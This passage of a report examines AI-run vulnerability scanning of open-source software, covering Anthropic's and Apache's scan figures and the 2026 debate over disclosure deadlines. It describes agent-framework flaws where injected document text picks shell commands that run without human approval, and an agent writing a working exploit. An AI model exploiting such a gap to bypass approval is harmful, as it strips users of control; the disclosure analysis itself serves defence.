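Publication clearly helped Flowise's users, who had more than half a year to update before the first known attempts to exploit the flaw. If the developers had released version 3.0.6 without mentioning it, many users would have had no reason to hurry. PraisonAI's users had far less time. Without an advisory, the probe would have come later, perhaps much later, since the scanner's operator might never have noticed a setting in an old server file. But the owners of those servers would not have known that strangers could run their agents.

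Keeping quiet about a flaw also protects users less than it used to. Clark cites evidence that AI can now help attackers work out a flaw from its fix and produce a working attack within minutes. Once a fix is available, publishing an advisory is therefore usually better, whatever one thinks of secrecy before then. Maintainers can reduce the risk by checking for the same mistake elsewhere before they publish, and by releasing the fix and all public notices together.

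### When a scan leaves no record

A scanner who publishes nothing may still do a lot of good by reporting flaws privately and helping to fix them, but nobody outside the project can take that work into account. If a team spent 100 hours on LangChain and found nothing, LangChain's advisory count would still be six, as if nobody had looked, and the next team might spend another 100 hours on the same code.

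Private security work can make a project look better or worse than it should. Under Wu and colleagues' two-year rule, a project that fixes every reported flaw without publishing advisories can earn the top security mark, while one that publishes an advisory for each fix loses it.

Ordinary public issues can also be useful records. elfrost reported the five PraisonAI items in one, and anyone can read the issue and the resulting fixes, though neither adds to the advisory count. elfrost also published the exact version scanned, the tools and the command for repeating the scan.

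Those details show that elfrost relied mainly on pattern matching, which is poor at finding a missing login. Without them, a developer might have taken the scan's report of no critical findings on 16 May as a sign that PraisonAI was safe. A month later, GitHub published 38 advisories in one day.

Once the maintainers have fixed any serious flaws, a scanner who wants to keep the findings private could still publish the project's name, the version, the method and the hours spent. A few lines would be enough to let others know which projects somebody has examined.

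## AI-run scans by Anthropic and the Apache Software Foundation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searches open-source software for flaws. It keeps most of its findings private but publishes running totals on a dashboard. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts the Apache web server and many other open-source projects, scanned its own code with one of Anthropic's models.

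The two programs use similar tools and differ mainly in who initiates the scan. As an outside party, Anthropic chooses which projects to scan and contacts the maintainers when it has something to report. Apache asked its own project teams to take part and to explain what their software should protect.

Neither program has published results for an AI agent framework. Anthropic's public lists of advisories name about 50 projects, such as OpenSSL, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel. More than 600 other projects have received reports but remain unnamed, so agent frameworks may be among them.

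### From candidates to fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies and foundations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects itself.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the usual process for handling a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, somebody looks for an existing fix and then writes a detailed report to the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without this check.

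The May figures below come from Anthropic and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Upheld by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
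| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |

In May, 88 of the findings had a CVE number or a GitHub advisory. By November there were 733 such identifiers, though one finding can have both kinds.

Anthropic's models find candidates much faster than people can review them. Between the two dates, the models added about 91 candidates a day and the outside firms reviewed about 27, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. If each review takes four hours, toward the low end of CNCF's estimate, 63 people would need a year of full-time work to clear that backlog, not counting the candidates the models would add in the meantime.

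Maintainers may be falling behind too. They had acknowledged 91 percent of the reports by May but only 71 percent by November, although some of the November reports were probably too recent for a reply.

The November figures show that the firms had upheld 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by the reviewed route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many bugs it knows are real, yet it had sent out 3,225 reports that no outside firm had checked. This may be partly because many of the other 4,147 upheld findings are duplicates or had already reached maintainers. Otherwise, Anthropic should send the checked findings before unchecked ones.

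### Scanned projects and reported projects

In their accounts of the May figures, Help Net Security says Anthropic scanned 281 projects, while Anthropic says it scanned more than 1,000. The 23,019 candidates would average about 82 per project by the first count and at most 23 by the second.

Anthropic's project count is the right figure to use for scans. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quotes the dashboard as it stood in May. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities "across 281 open source projects", so 281 counts the projects that had received at least one report, as does the November figure of 680.

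More than 700 scanned projects had therefore received no report by May. Some may have had dozens of candidates waiting for review, so their users can't assume the scans found nothing.

### Which candidates the firms reviewed

The firms upheld 90.8 percent of the 1,900 candidates they reviewed in the first months. That rate would apply to the other 21,119 only if the firms had reviewed a random sample, and they almost certainly didn't. Echo, a software supply chain company, makes this objection in an analysis reported by Help Net Security.

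Anthropic's figures show that the selection was uneven. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical, and people had assessed 1,752 of them (28 percent). That leaves only about 150 reviews for the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings (less than 1 percent). Reviewers upheld about nine in ten in both groups, but the lower-rated sample is weak evidence about nearly 17,000 candidates because it is small and Anthropic doesn't explain why those cases were chosen.

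If *q* is the share of the unreviewed candidates that are real, the May total of real flaws is

1,726 + 21,119*q*

If *q* is 90.8 percent, about 20,900 of the candidates are real. If *q* is 50 percent, the total is about 12,300, and if it is 20 percent, about 5,900. All three totals are compatible with the 1,900 reviews.

The later reviews are somewhat reassuring. By November the firms had checked about 4,480 more candidates and upheld roughly 96 percent of them, so accuracy did not fall as the reviews continued. However, newer models had produced some of those candidates, and Anthropic still gives priority to the most severe. Anthropic could settle how accurate the unreviewed candidates are with fairly little work by checking 300 of them at random. At four hours each, this would take 1,200 hours. If 90 percent proved real, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

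"Upheld" is also a generous category because it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model. Many maintainers would not call these vulnerabilities.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, writes that of the five findings Mythos reported in the command-line download tool curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to estimate an error rate, and curl is an unusually well-examined project, so there may have been little left to find.

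### Fixes that Anthropic can't see

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. The complaint was fair in June, when Anthropic had revealed very few findings.

A low count can have innocent causes. In May, many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for preparing a fix. Some maintainers also fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and the dashboard counts those fixes only if Anthropic finds them by searching the project's code with Claude. It also excludes fixes made before Anthropic's report. Garrity found 18 revealed findings that were already fixed when Anthropic reported them.

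The 90-day period no longer explains much, because by 2 November, 164 days had passed since the May update. Even if all 629 known fixes were for the 1,596 findings reported by the May update, more than 900 of those findings would still have no known fix, apart from any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates. Unnoticed fixes may explain some of the gap, and a shortage of maintainers' time surely explains much of the rest. In May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

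Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's totals with Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry per finding. In the late-summer version, the dashboard counted 421 fixes, but the ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and had not checked it enough.

Garrity also questioned the high share of upheld findings, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or when somebody edits its details, so a withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false alarm. Duplicates still take up maintainers' time, however. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many findings it had already reported were duplicates of one another.

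The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash of the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This prevents Anthropic from rewriting a failed prediction, but an outsider who sees only the hash still can't tell whether the flaw is real.

### Reports straight from the model

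On 8 October 2026 Anthropic offered maintainers OSS Scanner, a free service that scans their projects at intervals and sends them the model's reports without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck.

According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a project's core maintainers can apply to join by proposing a change to a public GitHub repository. Anthropic considers each case separately and looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify, which could exclude many agent frameworks.

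The reports arrive by email, with steps for reproducing each flaw and sometimes a proposed fix. No person at Anthropic or an outside firm checks them first. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Unchecked reports have no fixed deadline for publication.

Before the launch, penetration testers, who attack software with permission, assessed 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. The findings came from 48 projects.

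| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's standard for a private report | 85 |
| Real, but already known or a copy of another finding | 11 |
| Invalid | 1 |

One invalid finding in 97 is an excellent result. The true share of invalid findings could still be as high as about 6 percent by Wilson's formula, and the test left out findings with lower ratings. Anthropic warns that reports can overstate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions.

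Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once.

Cornelißen (2026) is more skeptical in the German commentary *OSS Scanner*, arguing that Anthropic has solved its own shortage of reviewers by giving the work to maintainers, and that whether this helps them depends on how much time they have. Anthropic partly concedes the point, since it recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws. For those projects, the service seems worthwhile, because they hear about flaws sooner and can pause the reports or leave. Leaving stops only the unchecked reports from this service, while Anthropic's ordinary scans and reports continue.

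The dashboard suggests that maintainers don't always get to choose either. In May, Anthropic said it sent unchecked reports when maintainers asked for them. By November, it described sending reports directly, without an outside check, as a general option, and a maintainer's request as another reason to use it.

GitHub and Microsoft took the opposite approach in a pilot, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team could read.

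### What a model can't learn from the code

Claude's severity ratings were less reliable than its findings. Help Net Security describes 27 findings that had received CVE numbers by May. Claude had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments.

One of the eight was in Temporal, a program for running long tasks. Claude described an attacker taking control of other customers' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about. Someone who knows how Temporal is deployed can see these limits quickly, but a model with only the source code may not.

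On the November dashboard, the outside firms' severity ratings match Claude's for 88 percent of 1,868 findings. They agreed much less often on the most severe findings, keeping only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. A maintainer who starts with everything Claude marked "critical" would spend a lot of time on less urgent problems.

### Apache's threat models

Apache tried to supply the missing information before scanning. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* gives two reasons for the effort. People from Alpha-Omega had run trial scans of two Apache projects that produced specific, well-reasoned findings. Apache also expected outsiders to send more and more AI-written reports, and preferred to run such scans itself with the projects' help.

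Apache's security team invited projects to write threat models. The committees that run 75 projects, with more than 180 repositories, signed up. An AI tool from Alpha-Omega helped draft the documents, and the committees corrected and completed them. Apache's security staff then checked that each one was right and matched the code.

A threat model for a program built around `run_bash`, the shell tool with an approval step, might contain these lines:

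```text
Trusted        the person who starts the program
Not trusted    documents the agent reads, and all text from the model
Must hold      no command runs until a person approves it
Out of scope   damage from a command that a person approved
```

This lets a scanner drop the finding that a command can delete files, which it might otherwise report, and look for a way to run a command without anyone typing "y".

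Over three days in August 2026, Apache scanned 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5, using Project Glasswing's scanning software unchanged. Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Sensitive findings went first to the affected project's private mailing list, and that project's committee decided what to do about them. Apache ordered the reports by how soon maintainers should address them, so a severe flaw in unreachable code would not come first.

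Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than scanning without one. Apache attributes this to the model spending less effort on rediscovering deliberate design decisions. Apache doesn't say whether it scanned the same repositories both ways. If it compared different ones, the cheaper group may have had less code. The figure also excludes the time volunteers and security staff spent on 75 threat models, although they can reuse them in later scans.

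The claims about false alarms are vaguer. Apache reports "low levels of false positives" in the August scans but gives no rate, and it doesn't publish the number of findings or fixes. Its stronger claim, that context "drastically reduced" false positives, concerns an older scanning system that Apache's staff built. Apache hasn't yet shown how large this effect is, but it is plausible, because a lack of context caused many of the false alarms in other scans, such as Trend Micro's.

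A threat model can also lead a scanner to dismiss real flaws. If Google's threat model for its Agent Development Kit had assumed that only the developer could reach the development assistant, a scanner using it would have dismissed the missing login, even though Google's own deployment command exposed the assistant to strangers. Apache checks each threat model against the code, which guards against such mistakes if the reviewers also look at how people deploy the software. Scanning a few repositories with and without a threat model, and reading the findings the scanner dismissed, would show how often this happens.

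### Asking first

The code is public, so the maintainers' consent matters here only for the use of their time. Apache's committees knew that findings were coming and had already said which ones they wanted. They are probably more likely to read a report than a volunteer who gets one from a stranger, though Apache hasn't published figures to confirm this.

Asking maintainers before scanning leaves out projects that don't answer. Projects with no security policy or no active maintainers, like some in the Ada Logics audit, are unlikely to write a threat model or apply for a scan, and Anthropic advises overwhelmed teams against joining OSS Scanner. Users of all these projects still need someone to look for flaws. An outside scan can do that, but with less context, and there may be nobody to fix the flaws it finds.

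Anthropic could combine the two approaches by drafting a short threat model from a project's documentation and asking the maintainers to correct it before sending any findings. A maintainer can correct a page of assumptions much faster than investigate ten reports based on a wrong assumption. If nobody replies, Anthropic can still have an outside firm check the most serious candidate findings and report those.

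### Who does the work, and who benefits

Many maintainers object to unrequested scans because volunteers have to do the resulting work while the scanner gets the credit. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 CVE records published in 2026 by 29 October, more than double the number a year earlier. It notes that most people who handle reports to open-source projects are unpaid.

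The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) warns AI developers against using open source as a testing ground for its own sake or as "leverage to win enterprise contracts", though it accuses no company of bad faith. Anthropic does have something to gain, because it sells Claude Security, a tool that scans companies' code, and finding thousands of flaws in famous projects is good advertising for it.

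Anthropic replies that attackers will soon be able to run the same scans. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement, argues that such capabilities will spread, possibly to people who won't use them safely, and that defenders should use the time before then. The flaws are in the code whether or not Anthropic looks for them. Garrity's 18 findings that somebody had fixed before Anthropic's report support this argument, because they show that others may also find the flaws Anthropic finds.

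This is a good argument for scanning, but a weaker one for sending maintainers everything the scan produces. If a team can handle five reports a month, sending it 50 unchecked ones could delay the fix for the most dangerous flaw, because the team has to find that flaw among them first. Withholding the other 45 is also risky, because attackers may find those flaws in the meantime. Whoever runs the scan should therefore sort and check the reports, and attach a tested fix where possible.

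Anthropic has given $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to Apache to help with this problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a further $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers secure their software. The credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but they can't pay a maintainer to review a patch and release it. Based on the dashboard's figures, more help with review and release would do the most good.

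## The 2026 dispute over secrecy and deadlines

Anthropic and Apache both report serious flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them. This works only if attackers don't find the flaws first. In April 2026, open-source maintainers began to argue about whether they could still rely on that, now that anyone can use a language model to search the same code for flaws.

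### How 90 days became the usual deadline

People who find flaws have long disagreed about whom to tell. Supporters of full disclosure published everything immediately, because companies often ignored private reports and users deserved to know. Companies replied that this helped attackers before a fix existed. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline, so that maintainers can't put off the fix forever.

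Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the usual deadline. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a 2015 dispute in which Google kept to its deadline and published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Waiting would have protected users better in that case, but companies would take a deadline less seriously if Google waived it whenever they asked.

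Project Zero used to publish after 90 days or once a fix was out. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, it then tried waiting the full 90 days even when the fix came early. This gave users time to install the fix and developers time to correct an incomplete one.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI generally follows a project's own reporting procedure, prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting, and avoids public issue trackers. It validates each finding and includes steps to reproduce it where possible. If an automated system found the flaw, a security engineer reviews the report before OpenAI sends it.

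OpenAI and Google differ most on what happens next.

| Clause | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None fixed | 90 days |
| Extra time | Decided case by case | 30 days for users to update, if the fix meets the deadline |
| No fix or no answer | May publish, or inform a government agency or coordination center | Publishes when the deadline passes |
| Early public notice | None by default | Recipient, product and dates, within about a week |

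OpenAI usually waits for the maintainers' consent before publishing. This helps volunteers who need more than three months, but OpenAI reserves the right to publish if the maintainers are unresponsive or don't act "with appropriate diligence". It doesn't define either condition, so a slow team can't tell how long it has, and Google's rule, though stricter, is easier to plan around.

Anthropic normally allows 90 days too, but the unchecked reports from its OSS Scanner have no fixed deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers all open-source software, and closed-source software only where the company has permission to test it.

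Google's early notices date from July 2025 (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier fixing a flaw and device makers passing the fix on to users. The notices contain little detail. For example, an entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks", dated 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

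Apple's frameworks contain so much code that this entry gives an attacker little help. The same notice about a small agent framework might narrow the search to a few thousand lines, so people who scan small projects shouldn't copy this clause.

### Stanley's proposal

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a collection of open-source programs for running cloud services. On 28 April 2026, Stanley started a discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) on the oss-security mailing list. OpenStack was receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the reported flaws, and to stop handling them under embargo.

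Stanley worried that companies train their models on users' conversations, so a developer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might teach the model about it. Stanley also worried that another person could ask the same model to look at the same code.

The first worry is the weaker one. In a follow-up the next day, Stanley passed on colleagues' objections that some business contracts forbid such training and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. OpenStack's embargoes last at most 90 days, so they would end before then. Stanley didn't entirely trust the contracts and doubted the delay would stay that long.

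Colleagues also objected that these models are slow and expensive, so anyone can find a flaw with one only in the sense that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, replied that a determined attacker can run a small model many times. If each run independently has a 5 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, 50 runs have a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

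Stanley also had practical reasons for working in public. The volume of secret reports was leading to accidents that broke embargoes. Many developers relied on language models and resisted being told not to use them for secret fixes. Public reports would also let more people help. For the time being, though, Stanley settled on a milder rule of avoiding embargoes unless necessary and being careful with public models during one.

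### How often people find the same flaw

Several maintainers confirmed that duplicate reports were arriving quickly. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same issues within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's lead developers, saw duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In one 2026 kernel case, a second researcher reported a networking flaw nine hours after the first.

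ROI AI, a company that posted in the thread from its sales address, thought the problem of duplicate reports was exaggerated. It had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. But reporters can't see what else a maintainer receives, and Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out that some projects no longer answer poor reports, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence.

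None of the maintainers gave a rate for duplicate reports, such as the share of flaws that a second person reports within 30 days. The duplicates suggest that attackers can find the same flaws, but they come from people who report what they find, so they don't show how many attackers have looked. The kernel is also one of the most heavily searched programs, so a flaw in a little-known agent framework may well stay unnoticed for longer.

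### The Linux kernel's rule

The kernel's developers went further than Stanley. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, Tarreau wrote new rules that arrived with Linux 7.1. *Security bugs*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to "treat it as public". The developers' reason is that several researchers find such bugs at around the same time, often on the same day.

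Under this rule, the reporter describes the bug on a public mailing list but keeps the reproducer (the code that triggers the bug) private, though maintainers can ask for it. The developers release fixes for public bugs immediately. For a bug that is still secret, they may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that large users can test it and prepare to install it.

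The kernel's one-week limit on secrecy starts when a fix is ready, whereas Google's 90-day deadline starts when the bug is reported. A kernel bug could in principle stay secret for months if nobody managed to fix it, but for only one more week once a fix was ready.

The rule is easy to apply, but the tool somebody used is a poor guide to how hard a flaw is to find. A specialist might spend three weeks guiding a model to an obscure flaw, while another person might find one by hand that a model would spot in a minute. The flaw that Porat found in LangChain, largely by reading the code, could have been easy or hard for a model to find.

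A scanner could instead test how easy the flaw is to find by asking ten fresh copies of the model to look for vulnerabilities in the same code, without any hints. If five of them find the flaw, other people have probably found it too. If none do, secrecy is more likely to hold for a few weeks, though an attacker might still succeed with a better prompt. Running the model on the scanner's own computer would avoid sharing the results with anyone.

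### Whether publication without a fix is careless

ROI AI objected that "pushing vuln reports to public is careless", as quoted in Bachmeyer's reply. In an earlier message, the company argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones add time pressure and help attackers. It also said it would not have reported one serious OpenStack bug if it had known the project would make the report public. A project that wants to work in public should therefore say so in its security policy, or it may lose reports from people who expected secrecy.

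Bachmeyer replied that maintainers can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet about the result. If secrecy slows the fix, Bachmeyer would rather refuse the embargo and finish the patch in public.

Another contributor, Lucas Holt, asked people who go public to include at least a possible patch, so that they don't just leave the work to a stranger. Brian May warned that a simple patch can look good and still be dangerous, citing Debian's 2006 change to its copy of the OpenSSL cryptography library, which left users with keys that attackers could guess. A proposed patch saves time only if a maintainer can review it properly.

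Tarreau prefers a third approach, which is to fix the flaw in public without saying that it affects security. Tarreau leaves unneeded details out of the description of the change and releases the new version quickly. But people who maintain their own copies of the software may then skip an urgent fix. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, quoted by Demi Marie Obenour, said this does happen when there is no warning. Outsiders may also work out what a quiet fix is for. In the kernel case with the nine-hour duplicate, one did and made it public, which ended the embargo.

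### When secrecy still helps

Bachmeyer is right that an attacker may already know about a secret flaw. Secrecy can still be useful, though, because publishing the flaw makes it certain that attackers will know. A simple model shows when publication is worth that risk.

Suppose that attackers who have no inside information discover the flaw at a constant rate of *r* per day, and that maintainers fix it after *T* days. If the report stays private, attackers have the flaw before the fix for an average of

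*T* − (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ)/*r* days

If the report is public, they have it for all *T* days. The table gives the average for private reports at two invented rates of discovery.

| Days until a private fix | Attackers' head start at 2% a day | Attackers' head start at 20% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 days | 3.2 days |
| 30 | 7.4 days | 25 days |
| 90 | 48 days | 85 days |

If a fix takes the same time either way, private handling always gives attackers less time, so publication is only worthwhile if it speeds up the fix. If public help produced a fix in five days, attackers would have five days to exploit the flaw. That is better than a private fix in 30 days at either discovery rate, but worse than a private fix in seven days, even at a discovery rate of 20 percent a day.

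The model treats one attacker who knows about the flaw as equal to a thousand, which makes publication look better than it is. It also leaves out the time users take to install a fix. Still, it suggests that the duplicates are a good argument against a 90-day embargo but a poor one against a seven-day embargo. To support his claim in the thread that embargoes "have always been a very poor idea", Renaud Allard would need to show that public work is much faster.

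### An attack from a rumor

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened when Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, worked on a fix in public. In August, he received a private report of a path traversal flaw found with Claude Fable. Such a flaw lets a visitor request files outside the folder a website is meant to share.

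Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for this general type of problem in the affected code. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related issues. The agent then wrote a working attack on a local server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy opened a public pull request with the fix so that others could review it. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried this kind of attack.

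The agent's success is the stronger evidence, because Madhavapeddy knows what information it had. The requests could be a coincidence, since automated scanners constantly try path traversal on public websites and the account includes no comparison with an ordinary day. The timing would be much more convincing if the website had received no such requests in the previous month.

Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent based on GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 (87 percent) when it had their public descriptions and one (7 percent) when it didn't. Madhavapeddy takes this as a sign that embargoes no longer work, since an agent needs only a direction to search in. But the large difference is a reason to keep the description secret for as long as possible. Newer models would do better in both tests, and their results without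 a description are the ones that matter for an embargo.

Madhavapeddy also cites the average time from a patch to the first attack, which has reportedly fallen to minus seven days, so the first attack comes a week before the patch on average. This figure has a similar limit, because it covers only exploited flaws and leaves out any that maintainers fixed in secret and nobody attacked.

The cohttp case therefore suggests a different approach from Stanley's proposal. If a public fix can lead to attacks within minutes, maintainers should prepare the fix in private and publish it together with the new release. GitHub lets them prepare it in a temporary private copy of the repository. The drawback is that fewer people can check the fix, and Madhavapeddy made the cohttp fix public so that more people could check it.

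### Junk reports, and too many good ones

All of these plans depend on maintainers having time to read the reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes how the curl project dealt with a flood of worthless ones. Curl stopped paying for reports and left the bug bounty platform HackerOne. It returned a month later, still without payments, because email and GitHub had worked less well.

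In April 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that junk reports were no longer a problem. Reports had become more frequent and better, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities was higher than before the AI boom. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but models were also improving, and it is unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from OpenSSF and CNCF, noticed better reports across many projects a few months into the year.

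Good reports also take time to evaluate. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports on GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, roughly 240 times the earlier monthly rate. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a report, so 40 would take one to eight weeks of full-time work.

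Long reports take up more of maintainers' time. In *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, Larson (2026) complains about reports as long as a blog post, with more than five headings. Larson proposes that projects limit a first report to six sentences and perhaps a short demonstration script. Under this proposal, the reporter would leave out a severity score and let the maintainers decide whether the behavior is a vulnerability. Kernel developers similarly ask for plain text with the important facts first.

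Aniszczyk and colleagues ask for more: a private demonstration, a proposed patch, tests that would catch the flaw if it returned, and a statement of how the reporter used AI. CNCF also wants reporters to give their scanner the project's threat model and to test that their patch works. A reporter can satisfy both sides by sending six sentences first and offering to send the rest.

### What a silent scanner owes

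A scanner who publishes nothing may be reporting every serious flaw privately or telling nobody. In the second case, the flaws stay secret with no deadline, and nobody is working on a fix.

Duplicate discovery makes silence much harder to defend. If the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is 2 percent a day, the chance that one has found it within 90 days is about 83 percent. A scanner who stays silent might hope that an honest researcher will find and report the flaw first, but can't know that this will happen and already has the information needed to report it.

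Volunteer scanners never promised anything to a project's users, which is a good reason not to demand a patch or months of free work from them. But it hardly justifies withholding six sentences about a flaw they have already confirmed, when the flaw could let a stranger run commands on other people's computers.

Contracts can also require scanners to keep their findings secret. According to Quartz (2026), companies in Project Glasswing originally had to keep their findings inside the program. In May, Anthropic told them that they could share findings with outsiders, including open-source maintainers, if they followed responsible disclosure standards. Before signing a confidentiality agreement, scanners should make sure it lets them report flaws to maintainers, since otherwise it leaves users unprotected.

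A scanner's duty to a project depends on how much they know about a finding. They don't have to send the project a list of thousands of raw matches. They can test an unverified finding or drop it. If it looks serious but is too hard to test, they can report it as unconfirmed, much as Cyata did with the suspected route to code execution in LangChain. A scanner who drops a finding shouldn't later count it as a vulnerability in a public total.

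Once the scanner has confirmed a flaw, they should report it privately to the maintainers. A count of flaws that doesn't name the affected projects is no substitute. If the project has no private channel, the package's public listing or commit history may contain a maintainer's address. If the scanner must ask publicly for a contact, Madhavapeddy's experience is a good reason not to mention the type of flaw or the affected file.

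### One confirmed flaw, step by step

Suppose a volunteer uses a language model to scan a small agent framework. The framework has a shell tool like `run_bash`, which must wait for a person to type "y" before running a command. The scan suggests that the program skips this step when an agent resumes a saved session. The volunteer installs the framework on a spare machine and resumes a saved session three times. Each time, a harmless command runs without approval.

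The first report could be this short:

```text
Version 2.3.1 skips command approval when an agent resumes a saved session.
Text in a document the agent read earlier can then choose the command.
I reproduced this three times on Linux with the default settings.
Version 2.2.0 asks for approval as expected.
A language model suggested the problem, and I tested it myself.
I can send a test script and a proposed fix.
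```

The volunteer also proposes a publication date. Thirty days would be reasonable, because the missing check is probably easy to add and other people could find the flaw by running the same model. The maintainers may have good reasons to ask for more time.

| What happens | Next step |
|---|---|
| The maintainers start on a fix | Help test it in private, then publish the advisory with the release |
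| They need more time and explain why | Agree on a new date |
| Somebody else reports the same flaw | Ask them to finish sooner, within days if possible |
| They say the behavior is intended | Ask them to document it, and publish the disagreement if users would be surprised |
| Nobody answers for a week | Write again and try another maintainer |
| Nobody answers for two weeks | Ask a coordination center such as CERT/CC for help |
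| Somebody is already attacking users | Warn the public at once and explain how to avoid the problem |

If nobody answers, the volunteer should publish on the proposed date. Waiting the usual 90 days would make sense if a team were working on a fix, but here it would only give attackers two more months to find the flaw. The notice should name the affected versions and tell users what they can do without a fix, such as turning off saved sessions or going back to version 2.2.0. It can leave out the test script. An attacker with a good model could probably write one from the description, but publishing the script would help attackers who couldn't, and it wouldn't help users protect themselves.

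The same goes for a project with no active maintainers. Some users will never see the notice, but those who do can switch to another framework.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has added legal deadlines to these customary ones. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives them three deadlines:

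- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

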